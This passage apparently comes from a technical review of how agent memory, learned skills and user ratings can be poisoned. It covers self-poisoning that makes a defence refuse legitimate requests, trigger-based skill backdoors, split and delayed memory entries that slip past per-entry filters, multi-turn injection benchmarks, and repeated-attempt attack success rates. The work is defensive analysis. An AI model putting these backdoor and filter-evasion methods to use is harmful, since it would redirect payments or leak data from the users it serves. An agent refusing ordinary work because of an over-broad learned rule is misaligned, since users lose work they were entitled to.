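These tests suggest that SED's main weakness is in turning a correctly judged run into a general rule. However, the tests are small and use one model for all of SED's components. As with PISmith's failed search against RAISED, an attacker with better feedback might still succeed.

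### Learning bad rules without an attacker

SED's judge also makes mistakes. In tests of legitimate but sensitive work, it sometimes labelled a run harmful because the agent had added an internal colleague to a channel, summarised a restricted channel for someone with access, or updated a field as asked. SED can then learn a restriction from a harmless run, which Noor and Jiang call self-poisoning. They describe cases of self-poisoning but did not measure how often it happens.

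Self-poisoning could affect models that resist prompt injection, since they also do sensitive work that a judge might misread. The original AgentDojo results for SED may understate the problem because, according to Noor and Jiang, the released evaluation code uses the benchmark's security checker to decide which runs to store. A real deployment has no such checker and must rely on the judge.

Shao and colleagues observed the opposite change in SE-Agent, a coding agent that became too willing to help. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and summarised useful strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context window, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although nobody had attacked the agent or retrained the model. The difference from SED may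 arise because SED stores only harmful runs, which teach it to refuse, while SE-Agent stores advice on completing programming tasks.

### Making the learned rule narrower

Noor and Jiang tested two ways to stop SED from writing rules that are too broad. In the contrastive method, the synthesizer receives the harmful run along with a similar legitimate example that the rule should allow. The idea comes from Membrane, another defence that learns from attacks.

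The other is a *broadness check*, which SED runs on each proposed rule before saving it. An LLM writes eight legitimate requests of the same kind, such as adding one person, adding several, or inviting someone from outside. The program flags the rule if it covers such actions without any condition about who requested them, or if an LLM decides that it would block the legitimate requests. The synthesizer then gets up to two attempts to narrow the flagged rule, which must still detect the original attack. If both fail, SED keeps the narrowest version that detects the attack.

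The table shows the percentage of legitimate requests completed. The prompt injection remained blocked in all 60 attempts in every condition.

| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned SED | 52 | 44 |
| With a matched legitimate example | 82 | 72 |
| With the broadness check | 88 | 60 |

Both methods help a good deal, but the results don't establish which is better. The difference on Nemotron could be due to chance, and the order reverses on gpt-oss-120b. The number of trials is also unclear. The paper describes two tasks and ten repetitions per condition, but the gpt-oss-120b figures of 44% and 72% can't come from 20 trials.

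The broadness check had a clearer advantage for requests to add several people at once. With the check, the agent completed these requests in 8 of 10 repetitions, compared with 3 of 10 when the synthesizer had a single legitimate example, which can't represent every kind of request. Over the 10 repetitions, 15 proposed rules needed no change, the check narrowed 9, and 1 stayed too broad.

Even so, the agent with the broadness check refused at least one legitimate request in half of the repetitions. In some cases, the rule explicitly allowed the request, but the agent refused because the request resembled the attack. Checking the rule's wording can't detect this. The system would have to test the agent with the new rule on some legitimate tasks, which would make every update slower and more expensive.

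### True experiences and invented warnings

Agents that learn how to do ordinary tasks can overgeneralise in the same way. *OEP* ("obsessive experience poisoning"; Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who is an ordinary user of an agent that carries lessons over to other sessions. The attacker submits an unusual problem with a correct solution that works only under its particular conditions, and adds a warning that any other method would lead to disaster. The agent confirms that the solution is correct, reflects on the case, and writes a rule to use the method much more widely.

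The invoice assistant might have a client whose bank requires an extra manual currency check. If the attacker adds a story about a supplier that went bankrupt after skipping the check, the assistant might start requiring it for every client.

The table compares agents that had learned from normal experience with agents that had also learned from the attacker's cases. Accuracy is in percent.

| Agent | School maths accuracy | Medical exam accuracy | Steps per tool task |
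| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple agent with GPT-4o | 91.4 → 40.3 | 87.1 → 42.9 | 1.18 → 2.87 |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 98.9 → 28.6 | 93.1 → 69.4 | 1.31 → 3.08 |

The wrong answers in maths and medicine are a loss of integrity. The tool tasks mainly show a loss of availability, because the agents still got 87% and 96% of them right but took more than twice as many steps, which takes more time and money.

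The warning raises the attack success rate far more than the solution does. On maths with GPT-4o, the rate was 8.9% with the problem alone, 14.6% with the solution added and 59.1% with the warning as well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, a tendency to give severe harms too much weight, which they think safety training strengthens. A simpler explanation is that a warning about what happens if you don't use a method comes close to telling the agent which rule to write. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The claim that the attack relies on correct experiences is also only partly true, because the solution is correct but the danger in the warning is made up.

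Checks for false or hostile content are a weak defence against OEP. An LLM that screened both user inputs and memories cut the success rates of four older attacks to below 15%, but cut OEP's only from 59.1% to 40.3%. Mixing in ordinary experience helps more. The attack had little effect when the attacker's cases were a small share of those the agent reflected on together, and the most effect when they were the only ones. A busy shared agent should therefore be harder to poison than a quiet one, provided it reflects on many users' cases at once. The rule persisted once the agent had learned it, and the success rate on tool tasks was still 72% after 50 more harmless queries.

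### Hidden behaviour in learned skills

An attacker may prefer a rule that has no effect on most work. Such a rule can create a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a trigger. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that edits a company's invoice spreadsheet. When the request includes a certain phrase, the agent makes the correct edit but also replaces the payment account with the attacker's. The paper's experiments used harmless substitutes, such as adding a record to an answer or writing a code in a cell.

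In the Trajectory Backdoor Attack (TBA), the attacker can only submit tasks and read the replies. The attacker includes examples of when the extra action is right and when it is wrong, and asks the agent to state the rule before applying it. The attacker repeats this over a variety of tasks and mixes in normal ones without the trigger. The records then show the same clearly stated rule followed by a successful result in many different tasks, which makes the rule look like useful knowledge for the evolver to keep.

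Luo and colleagues tested SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, two systems that write skills from past runs. The table shows how often, in percent, an agent using Qwen3-VL-235B both completed a triggered task correctly and performed the extra action.

| What the attacker's queries contain | SkillOpt | Trace2Skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trigger and action, without a stated rule | 6.1 | 18.3 |
| A statement of the rule | 20.6 | 46.7 |
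| The full TBA method | 45.6 | 51.1 |

Writing the rule directly into the skill file gave 51.7%, so an attacker with file access would have gained little. The agent completed only about half of the triggered tasks correctly, so these numbers are close to the maximum possible. When it completed one correctly, it also performed the extra action 91% of the time with SkillOpt and 98% with Trace2Skill.

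On tasks without the trigger, accuracy was 3 to 5 percentage points lower than for agents with clean skills, a difference most users wouldn't notice. With SkillOpt, 5 attack runs in a batch of 40 were enough for a 39.4% success rate. A skill poisoned with the standard attack still had a success rate between 42% and 47% after five later updates from harmless runs. Harmless runs probably don't weaken the rule because they don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts it.

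Better models can make this attack more effective. With GPT-5.5, TBA succeeded about 70% of the time on both systems. On maths, OEP succeeded 59.1% of the time with GPT-4o but 30.6% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. The attack on SED worked only on models that obeyed a stranger's hidden instruction over their user's wishes. In TBA and OEP, however, the attacker is a user, and a capable model may be better at working out the intended rule and stating it clearly. The system also matters, since GPT-5.4 had a success rate of 70.6% with SkillOpt but 46.7% with Trace2Skill.

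The main assumption behind these results is that the attacker's runs enter the batch the agent learns from. If each user has separate skills, the attacker would need to hijack an account. An operator can also choose to learn only from selected users. SED's broadness check probably wouldn't help here, because a rule that affects no ordinary requests isn't too broad.

### Successful runs that teach the wrong lesson

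*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only genuine successes. The attacker selects up to 15 verified runs in which some behaviour was correct under particular conditions, then attaches notes crediting the success to that behaviour. The system writes a skill that recommends the behaviour but leaves out the conditions. For example, the invoice assistant might correctly omit sales tax for several foreign clients, then learn to omit it for everyone.

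The attack success rate ranged from 17.9% to 95.7% across three kinds of task and two skill-writing systems. The highest of these six results, which the paper's abstract cites, came from Trace2Skill on PAWS, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Accuracy there fell from 78.6% to 3.8%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the skill was reliably leading the agent to the wrong answer. With AutoSkill, the other system, accuracy on the same test fell only from 80.0% to 57.6%.

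This attacker has more power than the one in TBA, who can't choose the runs or annotate them. The notes were essential in at least one case. On HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the full attack reduced AutoSkill's accuracy from 94% to 24%. When the attacker left out the notes, accuracy was 96%, so selecting true successes did no visible harm by itself. Operators could therefore get considerable protection by controlling who can add commentary to the records an agent learns from.

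Zhang and colleagues also found that openly hostile behaviour often fails to become a skill. In 36 trials of two earlier attacks, the skill-writing systems rejected the behaviour outright in 24, kept part of it in nine and learned all of it in three.

Once an agent has learned a hostile skill, blocking its effects isn't enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that controls on actions usually don't repair the memory or workflow that led to the action. Even if a bank stops one payment to the attacker's account, the spreadsheet agent will make the same change the next time it sees the trigger.

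### Learning from users' ratings

A user's rating is another form of the feedback $r$, and an agent can learn from it without any retraining. Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of past actions in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the reactions to those actions. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even when this harmed the user or the business. For example, a customer service agent could learn to offer refunds that nobody had requested. The researchers wrote the 40 cases to create this conflict, so the 60% doesn't measure how often it arises in normal use. But a customer could create the same conflict on purpose by giving top ratings to every refund.

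Companies can also use ratings to retrain the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes using "Love" reactions from Meta AI chatbot users to train a reward model, which scores the main model's possible replies during training. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received such a reaction. Some praise is also a bad training signal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real case in which a user responded positively after getting a model to break its safety rules.

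Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one user could exploit retraining to change a model for everyone. The user can write prompts and vote on replies but can't write the replies. The attacker therefore asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it appears. Training gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $s$, which compares its probability $P$ under the new model with its probability under the old one:

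$$s = \log P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

Training raises the score for upvoted replies and lowers it for downvoted ones. Having the model choose at random whether to make the false statement helps the attacker, because there would be nothing to upvote if the model never made it, and training could hardly make the statement more likely if it already appeared every time.

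The researchers retrained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them from the simulated attacker. The attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false description 5% of the time before the attack and 51% after, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. It was still 73% with only 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, so the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share.

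The effect was much less consistent when the model wrote its own answers. The model produced insecure code in 60% of programming answers, but it rarely repeated invented facts. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, false content appeared in only 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily make a model favour something it already knows how to do than teach it something new. The training method probably matters too. Most of the tests used KTO, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the reported rates were 11% for multiple choice and 5% for written answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but 11% is far below 51–65%.

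The attack takes a hundred or more votes. Ordinary users rate so few messages that, at the rate reported for Meta AI, it takes about 200,000 messages to collect 200 Love reactions. One determined person could supply that many reactions in a few days if the service allowed it. We don't know whether this would work on a commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues trained small models directly on the votes, while the Meta AI researchers combined their reward model with two others, for helpfulness and safety.

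A planted memory is text stored outside the model. It affects only people who use that memory store, it has to be retrieved, and someone who finds it can delete it. Retraining changes the model's weights, so a false lesson can influence answers to every user without being retrieved, and an operator can't remove it by deleting an entry. The provider has to return to an earlier version or train again without the malicious votes, which it can identify only if it has records of who cast them.

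Retraining gives the provider more time to catch the attack than saved memories do. An agent can save a memory and use it in the next session before anyone has looked at it, and SED needed only one bad run to start refusing legitimate requests. A provider decides when to retrain, can limit how many votes count from each user, and can test the new model before releasing it. General tests may not be enough, however. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, scores on a broad knowledge test hardly changed, so a provider would have to test for the particular falsehood or habit that the votes had promoted.

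## Why do checks on single steps miss slow attacks?

A provider can test a retrained model for weeks before anyone uses it, but an agent's memory changes during ordinary work, so any check on it has to be quick. Many checks look at one item at a time, such as a tool result, a new memory entry or an action. They can catch harm that is visible in that item, but they can miss harm that depends on a request the user hasn't made yet, a long series of earlier changes, or other entries in the same store.

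### How each entry can pass inspection

Suppose the invoice firm installs a filter that reads every proposed memory entry and rejects suspicious ones. It would probably reject an entry that sends all invoices to an unknown address, but the stranger could try less obvious attacks.

A *delayed trigger* is a condition that keeps a memory entry inactive until a certain kind of request arrives. For example, a stranger's email might say that a copy of the year-end accounts goes to an outside auditor, and give the stranger's own address as the auditor's. If the email arrives in February, the assistant handles ten months of invoices correctly. Anyone who tests the assistant the day after the email arrives will find nothing wrong.

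In *gradual drift*, a series of small changes moves the agent's goals or preferences. One email gets the assistant to copy a client's bookkeeper on that client's invoices, which is reasonable. A later email extends this to the client's other advisers, and another to the advisers of related companies. Each new habit resembles one already in memory. Eventually the assistant sends invoices to anyone an email calls an adviser, which the user would never have agreed to at the start. If a filter accepts any change smaller than $\theta$, $n$ changes in the same direction can move the agent by almost $n\theta$.

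A *split attack* combines memory entries that each look harmless into something harmful. For example, one entry records that the firm has a new outside bookkeeper, another that the bookkeeper gets a copy of each invoice, and a third gives the bookkeeper's email address. An honest firm could have all three in its memory. The assistant leaks invoices when it retrieves the entries together, but the filter checks them only one at a time.

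### Harm that appears only in combination

The benchmark *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) compared split and delayed attacks with direct ones. A separate paper from May 2026 with the same short name presents an attack for getting a trigger past selective memory systems.

The benchmark has 1,227 cases. A direct attack puts openly harmful content in one entry, such as a false claim that a company's software has moved to the attacker's server. A split attack spreads similar content over several entries, and a delayed attack adds a trigger condition to such content. The researchers tested ten models, from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5, and delivered the hostile content through user messages, tool results or messages from other agents. They then gave the agent a task meant to bring the content back. In the delayed cases, the task contained the trigger, so here too the results don't show how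 often the trigger would come up.

The table gives the percentage of these later tasks in which the agent gave the attacker's intended answer.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Delayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check on each new entry | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| LLM judge that reads each new entry | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 |
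| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Combined defences | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

The consistency check prevented 89% of the direct attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 56% of the split attacks and 64% of the delayed ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that checks at the write stage inherently miss some attacks, because they run before an entry's harm exists.

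That explanation fits split attacks better than delayed ones, because even a careful reader lacks the information needed to spot a split attack. The LLM judge was about equally effective against delayed and direct attacks, preventing 75% and 73% of them. More delayed attacks got through mainly because they succeeded so often without a defence. One of the paper's delayed examples is an instruction to send blind copies of month-end reports to an outside address. Both the condition and the address are in the text when the agent saves it, so a careful reader could object straight away. A test that checks only the agent's next action would miss the attack, because the agent does nothing unusual until the end of the month.

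### What splitting costs the attacker

Splitting also gives the attacker more ways to fail. Suppose an attack has $m$ parts, and each part independently passes the filter with probability $a$ and comes back for the later task with probability $r$. All of them reach the agent's context window with probability

$$(a \times r)^m$$

With made-up values of $a = 0.95$ and $r = 0.85$, an attack split into three parts succeeds 53% of the time. If the same filter passes only 10% of direct attacks, a direct attack succeeds 8.5% of the time. Without the filter, the split attack succeeds 61% of the time and the direct one 85%. Splitting therefore helps the attacker only when the filter is good at stopping direct attacks. The formula probably underestimates the split attack's success, because entries about the same subject tend to be retrieved together.

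The same weakness appeared in tests of the write-stage defences, where 39% of split attacks got past the filter but failed because the system didn't retrieve every part. When it did retrieve them all, the attack succeeded 84% of the time. Ranking memories by source reliability cut successful split attacks by two-thirds but hardly affected direct ones, probably because a split attack can fail if one part moves down the list, while a direct attack needs only one entry to stay near the top.

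Without any defence, split attacks succeeded slightly more often than direct ones, which the formula doesn't predict. Models may be more likely to question an openly harmful entry even after it has reached memory.

*MemIncept* describes an attack that generates sets of ordinary-looking queries designed to work together on an agent's memory. The attack uses sets because effective memory entries tend to look malicious, and harmless-looking ones tend to have little effect by themselves.

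### Finding the entries that caused the harm

After an agent does something harmful, an investigator can remove a retrieved entry and run the task again. Gao and colleagues use this to measure how memories work together. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the agent's response when entry $i$ is missing, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change when entries $i$ and $j$ are both missing. The interaction between the two entries is

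$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

The change is 1 if the assistant stops forwarding the invoice and 0 if it doesn't. If the assistant needs both the bookkeeper's role and the address, removing either entry or both stops the forwarding, so all three changes are 1 and $\Omega$ is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If two entries each contain the full instruction, removing one changes nothing and removing both stops the forwarding, so $\Omega$ is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$.

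An investigator who removes memory entries one at a time will find the parts of a split attack but may wrongly rule out both copies of a duplicated instruction. This is a problem in practice because agents write new copies of planted content as they act on it, as Yang and colleagues found.

In Gao and colleagues' split cases, the average interaction was positive, at 0.18, which supports the claim that the parts act jointly. Removing all the planted entries corrected 89% of the corrupted answers in split cases, 96% in direct cases and 92% in delayed cases. But the researchers knew which entries they had planted. A defender who didn't know this and had 20 retrieved memories would need 20 reruns to test each one separately and 190 more to test every pair.

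A defence that chooses which memory entries to test by how suspicious they look can miss the harmful one. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives the example of an airline-booking agent that retrieves several memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while an ordinary-looking one makes the agent send the payment to the attacker. A content check picks the suspicious entry, but only neutralising the ordinary-looking one changes what the agent does.

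### Starting with a hostile memory

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers study delayed triggers without waiting for one. It includes 104 tasks in which the agent's memory already contains hostile content when the test begins. A stored rule links an ordinary phrase, such as a mention of the user's standard testing procedure, to a harmful operation, such as revealing a password or damaging system files. The user then makes a normal request that contains the phrase.

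These tasks show whether an agent trusts its memory too much, but not how easily an attacker could have planted the rule. The full benchmark has 496 tasks. Its agents, including Hermes and OpenClaw, use real tools in an isolated environment, so a deleted file or a changed setting counts as evidence of harm regardless of what the agent says in its reply.

Li and colleagues score separately whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the attack, and whether it finished the user's task. They tested twelve models and report that agents that avoided harm had often failed to recognise the attack, and that the most damaging attacks worked through stored state or long chains of steps.

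The separate score for recognition matters more for a delayed trigger than for an ordinary prompt injection. If the invoice assistant doesn't use the false auditor's address this year because it made a mistake or never reached that step, a test that measures only harm will count the result as safe, even though the entry is still in memory and the assistant may follow it next year. An agent that recognises the entry can warn the user, who can delete it.

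### Drift in 2,614 simulated attacks

A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory. They studied slow drift, backdoor triggers, policy rewriting, and what they call chain poisoning. In an article carried by Stuff, the Regina researcher reports that slow drift and backdoor triggers could evade checks on single steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

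The risk also didn't always rise steadily. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying, then less worrying, before the attack developed. An operator who investigates an odd action could therefore see normal behaviour the next day and close the case too early. An alarm that goes off only after several consecutive increases in risk would also miss these attacks.

The article gives no success rates, names no models and doesn't explain how the researchers scored risk. It is evidence that these patterns occurred in simulation, but it can't show how common they were or how much a longer evaluation would have caught.

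*MemoryGraft* (2025) reports that poisoned records of past experience durably changed an agent's behaviour without a trigger word or condition. If each retrieval has only a small influence, an operator may have no single bad action to investigate. Each day's work may look much like the previous day's, so an evaluation would need to compare the agent's current behaviour with its behaviour from further back.

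### AgentLAB's five long attacks

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, provide success rates for several kinds of slow attack. Their benchmark, published in February 2026, has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments and covers five attack types:

- **Intent hijacking.** A malicious user persuades the agent to do a harmful task over several turns of conversation.
- **Tool chaining.** A malicious user breaks a harmful task into tool calls that look harmless separately.
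- **Objective drifting.** Web pages or other content gradually change what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, product descriptions can lead a shopping agent to favour a brand when its user asked for low prices.
- **Task injection.** Content that the agent reads adds a harmful task to the user's task and uses intermediate steps to make the connection seem natural.
- **Memory poisoning.** Content that the agent reads plants false preferences or justifications, which the agent later retrieves.

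One LLM plans the attack, another writes the texts and revises them based on the agent's responses, and a third judges whether the attack has worked. The attacker gets from 5 turns for task injection to 20 for tool chaining. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
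| Qwen-3 | 78.1 | 96.3 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3 | 90.4 | 67.4 | 86.6 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 94.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 94.6 | 73.7 | 21.5 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2 | 95.9 | 15.8 | 43.1 | 67.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2 | 73.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 38.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection but failed in 38.8% of memory-poisoning cases. A buyer who saw only the injection result might think the model was safe to use with untrusted email. However, the two figures don't compare two routes to the same harmful goal. In the memory cases, the later request is something the agent should refuse or handle with care, such as posting every line of a file that contains private data. The planted memory makes the request look routine for the user. In the invoice attack, by contrast, billing a client is a legitimate request, and the harm comes entirely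 from the planted entry.

Tool chaining succeeded most often against every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 73.3% of the harmful tasks when the attacker split them into separate tool calls, but 27.2% when the attacker used persuasion. A filter faces the same problem with split memories, except that here the agent itself judges the parts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards detect persuasion but not a series of calls that each look harmless.

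The paper reports an average success rate of about 70% for GPT-5.1, but its five figures for that model average 60%. The averages for the other models are correct.

### One injection compared with several

For task injection, Jiang and colleagues also tested a one-shot AgentDojo attack that inserts a single message telling the agent to put the harmful task first.

The table gives both success rates in percent and the difference in percentage points, with the largest increase first.

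| Model | One-shot injection | Long injection | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 | 50.7 | 86.8 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1 | 21.5 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 79.9 | 17.4 |
| Qwen-3 | 81.9 | 93.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0 | 43.1 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.1 almost never failed in the one-shot test but failed about one time in five against the longer attack. The failure rate barely changed for Gemini 3 Flash and didn't change for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a longer attack works better against only some models.

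The attacks differ in more than length. The one-shot message is a fixed text that AgentDojo published in 2024, and developers may have trained newer models to resist messages like it. The long attack uses new text, revises it and builds a plausible path from the user's task to the harmful one. For example, if the user asks for a calendar event and the attacker wants an email sent, the attack first gives the agent a reason to search the inbox. A well-written single message might have narrowed the difference in their results.

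The attacker also sees the agent's actions and responses, even when it controls only the content the agent reads. The stranger in the invoice example would see neither, so they couldn't adjust the next email based on what the assistant had just done.

To find out what made the attacks effective, Jiang and colleagues varied the number of turns and the number of times the attacker could optimise its text. They tested intent hijacking and task injection on GPT-4o and Qwen-3. Task injection succeeded about 80% of the time on GPT-4o with five turns, and levelled off at about 90% on Qwen-3 after three. More optimisation also helped, but less and more gradually, so they conclude that the number of turns matters more.

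The conclusion is plausible, although a turn and an optimisation step aren't equivalent. An attack that divides its task into several parts needs several turns to finish, however good the text is. No attack can happen without turns, so the steep rise from zero was partly inevitable. The result suggests that defenders may benefit from limiting how many pieces of untrusted content an agent reads during one task, even if the attacker has unlimited time to polish each one.

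All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so AgentLAB's success rates may not apply to current models. Pulipaka and colleagues tested newer models, but with a different attack, so their results don't show whether AgentLAB's attacks now succeed more or less often.

### A single-step check that often worked

AgentLAB also contains evidence that some single-step checks can stop slow attacks. One of its defences, a detector based on the small language model DeBERTa, checks the text each tool returns for malicious instructions. The table gives success rates averaged over the six models, in percent.

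| Attack | No defence | With the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective drifting | 56 | 15 |
| Task injection | 54 | 12 |
| Memory poisoning | 51 | 38 |

This detector prevented roughly three-quarters of the drift and injection attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so Jiang and colleagues are too pessimistic about it when they conclude that defences designed for one-shot attacks are hard to adapt to long ones. A slow attack can still use text that looks like an instruction at every step, and the detector needs to recognise only enough of those steps to interrupt the attack.

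The detector's weaker result against memory poisoning may have more to do with the attack's wording than with its delay. In that attack, the attacker revised each text until a judge found it covert enough to escape detection. The finished texts look like notes about the user's preferences. If an attacker revised drifting texts to escape detection in the same way, the detector might stop far fewer of them.

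Repeating the user's request to the agent at every round worked better against memory poisoning than the detector, lowering the attacks' average success rate to 32%. The rate fell most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 38.8% to 8.1%, but only from 63.3% to 56.8% for GPT-4o. For the invoice assistant, the reminder might help when a stored preference leads it away from the task. It would help less when the preference looks like part of the task, such as an instruction to copy the bookkeeper.

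## How much do one-shot tests understate the risk?

AgentLAB's longer attack succeeded more often than its one-shot attack against most models, but the two differed in several ways at once. A one-shot test gives the attacker one try, uses text that nobody has tailored to the defence, and stops scoring when the session ends.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt on a target succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, so

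$$\text{ASR@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, a one-shot test measures a 1% success rate, but the attacker succeeds against 14% of targets within 15 attempts and 63% within 100.

Targets usually differ, though. Suppose that 10% of them have a $p$ of 10% and the attack never works on the rest. The average is still 1%, so a one-shot test gives the same result as before, but now

$$\text{ASR@}15 = 0.1 \times (1 - 0.9^{15}) = 7.9\%$$

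and no number of attempts can raise it above 10%. Variation between targets lowers ASR@k for the same reason that variation between planted memories lowered the chance of a leak over ten sessions. The formula for independent attempts therefore gives an upper limit, provided the attacker's texts don't improve. The average also hides a lot from the owner of a vulnerable system, whose own risk after 15 attempts is 79%.

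### What developers report

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for different numbers of attempts in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates for Opus 4.5 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives them for Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which come from a newer benchmark.

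The last column of the table is the result of applying the formula to the one-attempt rate. All figures are percentages, and only the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 rows are comparable with each other.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 33.6 after 10 | 38 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 63 after 100 | 99 |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8 | 78.6 after 200 | 100 |
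| Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 after 15 | 7 |
| Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 after 15 | 3 |

Repeated attempts raised the attack success rate to 4 to 13 times the one-attempt rate. One-shot tests therefore understate the risk substantially, but always by less than the formula for independent attempts predicts. If attempts had been independent, the success rate against Opus 4.6 would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth attempt instead of the 200th. Some of the tested tasks were evidently much easier to attack than others. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded.

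Few developers have published anything similar. VentureBeat compared the safety documents available in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic's gave attack success rates by number of attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on its connectors to other services. Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta published AgentDojo results for its Llama models.

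According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, Anthropic developed the newer benchmark with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It covers 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks that work across many situations. If the 15 attempts come from that fixed collection, ASR@15 measures the effect of repeated attempts but not of revising the attack text after each failure.

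Failure rates are comparable only if they use the same unit, such as failures per attempt. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of attempts by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to find prompt injections. In Anthropic's comparison, the same model failed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, which implies an average rate of at least 1.5% per attempt if the attacks don't improve. That minimum is 30 times OpenAI's figure.

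Both numbers can be right, because OpenAI's covers direct injections by an attacker whose earlier attacks were used to train the model, while Anthropic's covers indirect injections from another source. A reader who saw only one number would get a very different idea of the model from a reader who saw only the other.

### Security Arena round by round

The attackers in Security Arena did revise their texts. Jain and colleagues rescored the 945 battles as if each had ended sooner, with these results in percent:

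| Battles end after round | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 | 11.4 |

The rise from round 1 to round 15 is weak evidence of adaptation because the overall first-round rate of 0.3% rests on only three wins. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed 4.7% of the time, less than half the measured 11.4%. But a true rate of 0.8% would account for the whole rise without any learning, and it would produce three or fewer first-round wins in about 1 experiment out of 18.

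The timing of the wins is more informative. The success rate among battles still running rose from 0.3% in round 1 to about 1.7% per round in rounds 2 and 3, then settled between 0.5% and 0.8%. If each battle had its own fixed chance of success per round, this rate should have stayed level or fallen as the easiest battles ended. At least a third of the 35 wins in the first three rounds should also have come in round 1, but only 3 did.

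The attackers' texts evidently got better after the first round. The attackers may have learned from the defender's reply or moved on from their most obvious idea. The history control suggests that the record of past attempts played some role, since attackers without one won none of their 36 battles. But zero wins in 36 battles is still compatible with a true ASR@15 of nearly 10%.

Jain and colleagues set the fifteen-round limit to save computing costs, and wins were still coming near the end, with 23 of the 108 in the last five rounds.

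### Defences that passed fixed tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, using text designed to beat each defence. Some protect against prompt injection and others against *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to make a model break its own safety rules. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences.

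| How the defence works | Defence and success rate of the adaptive attack |
| --- | --- |
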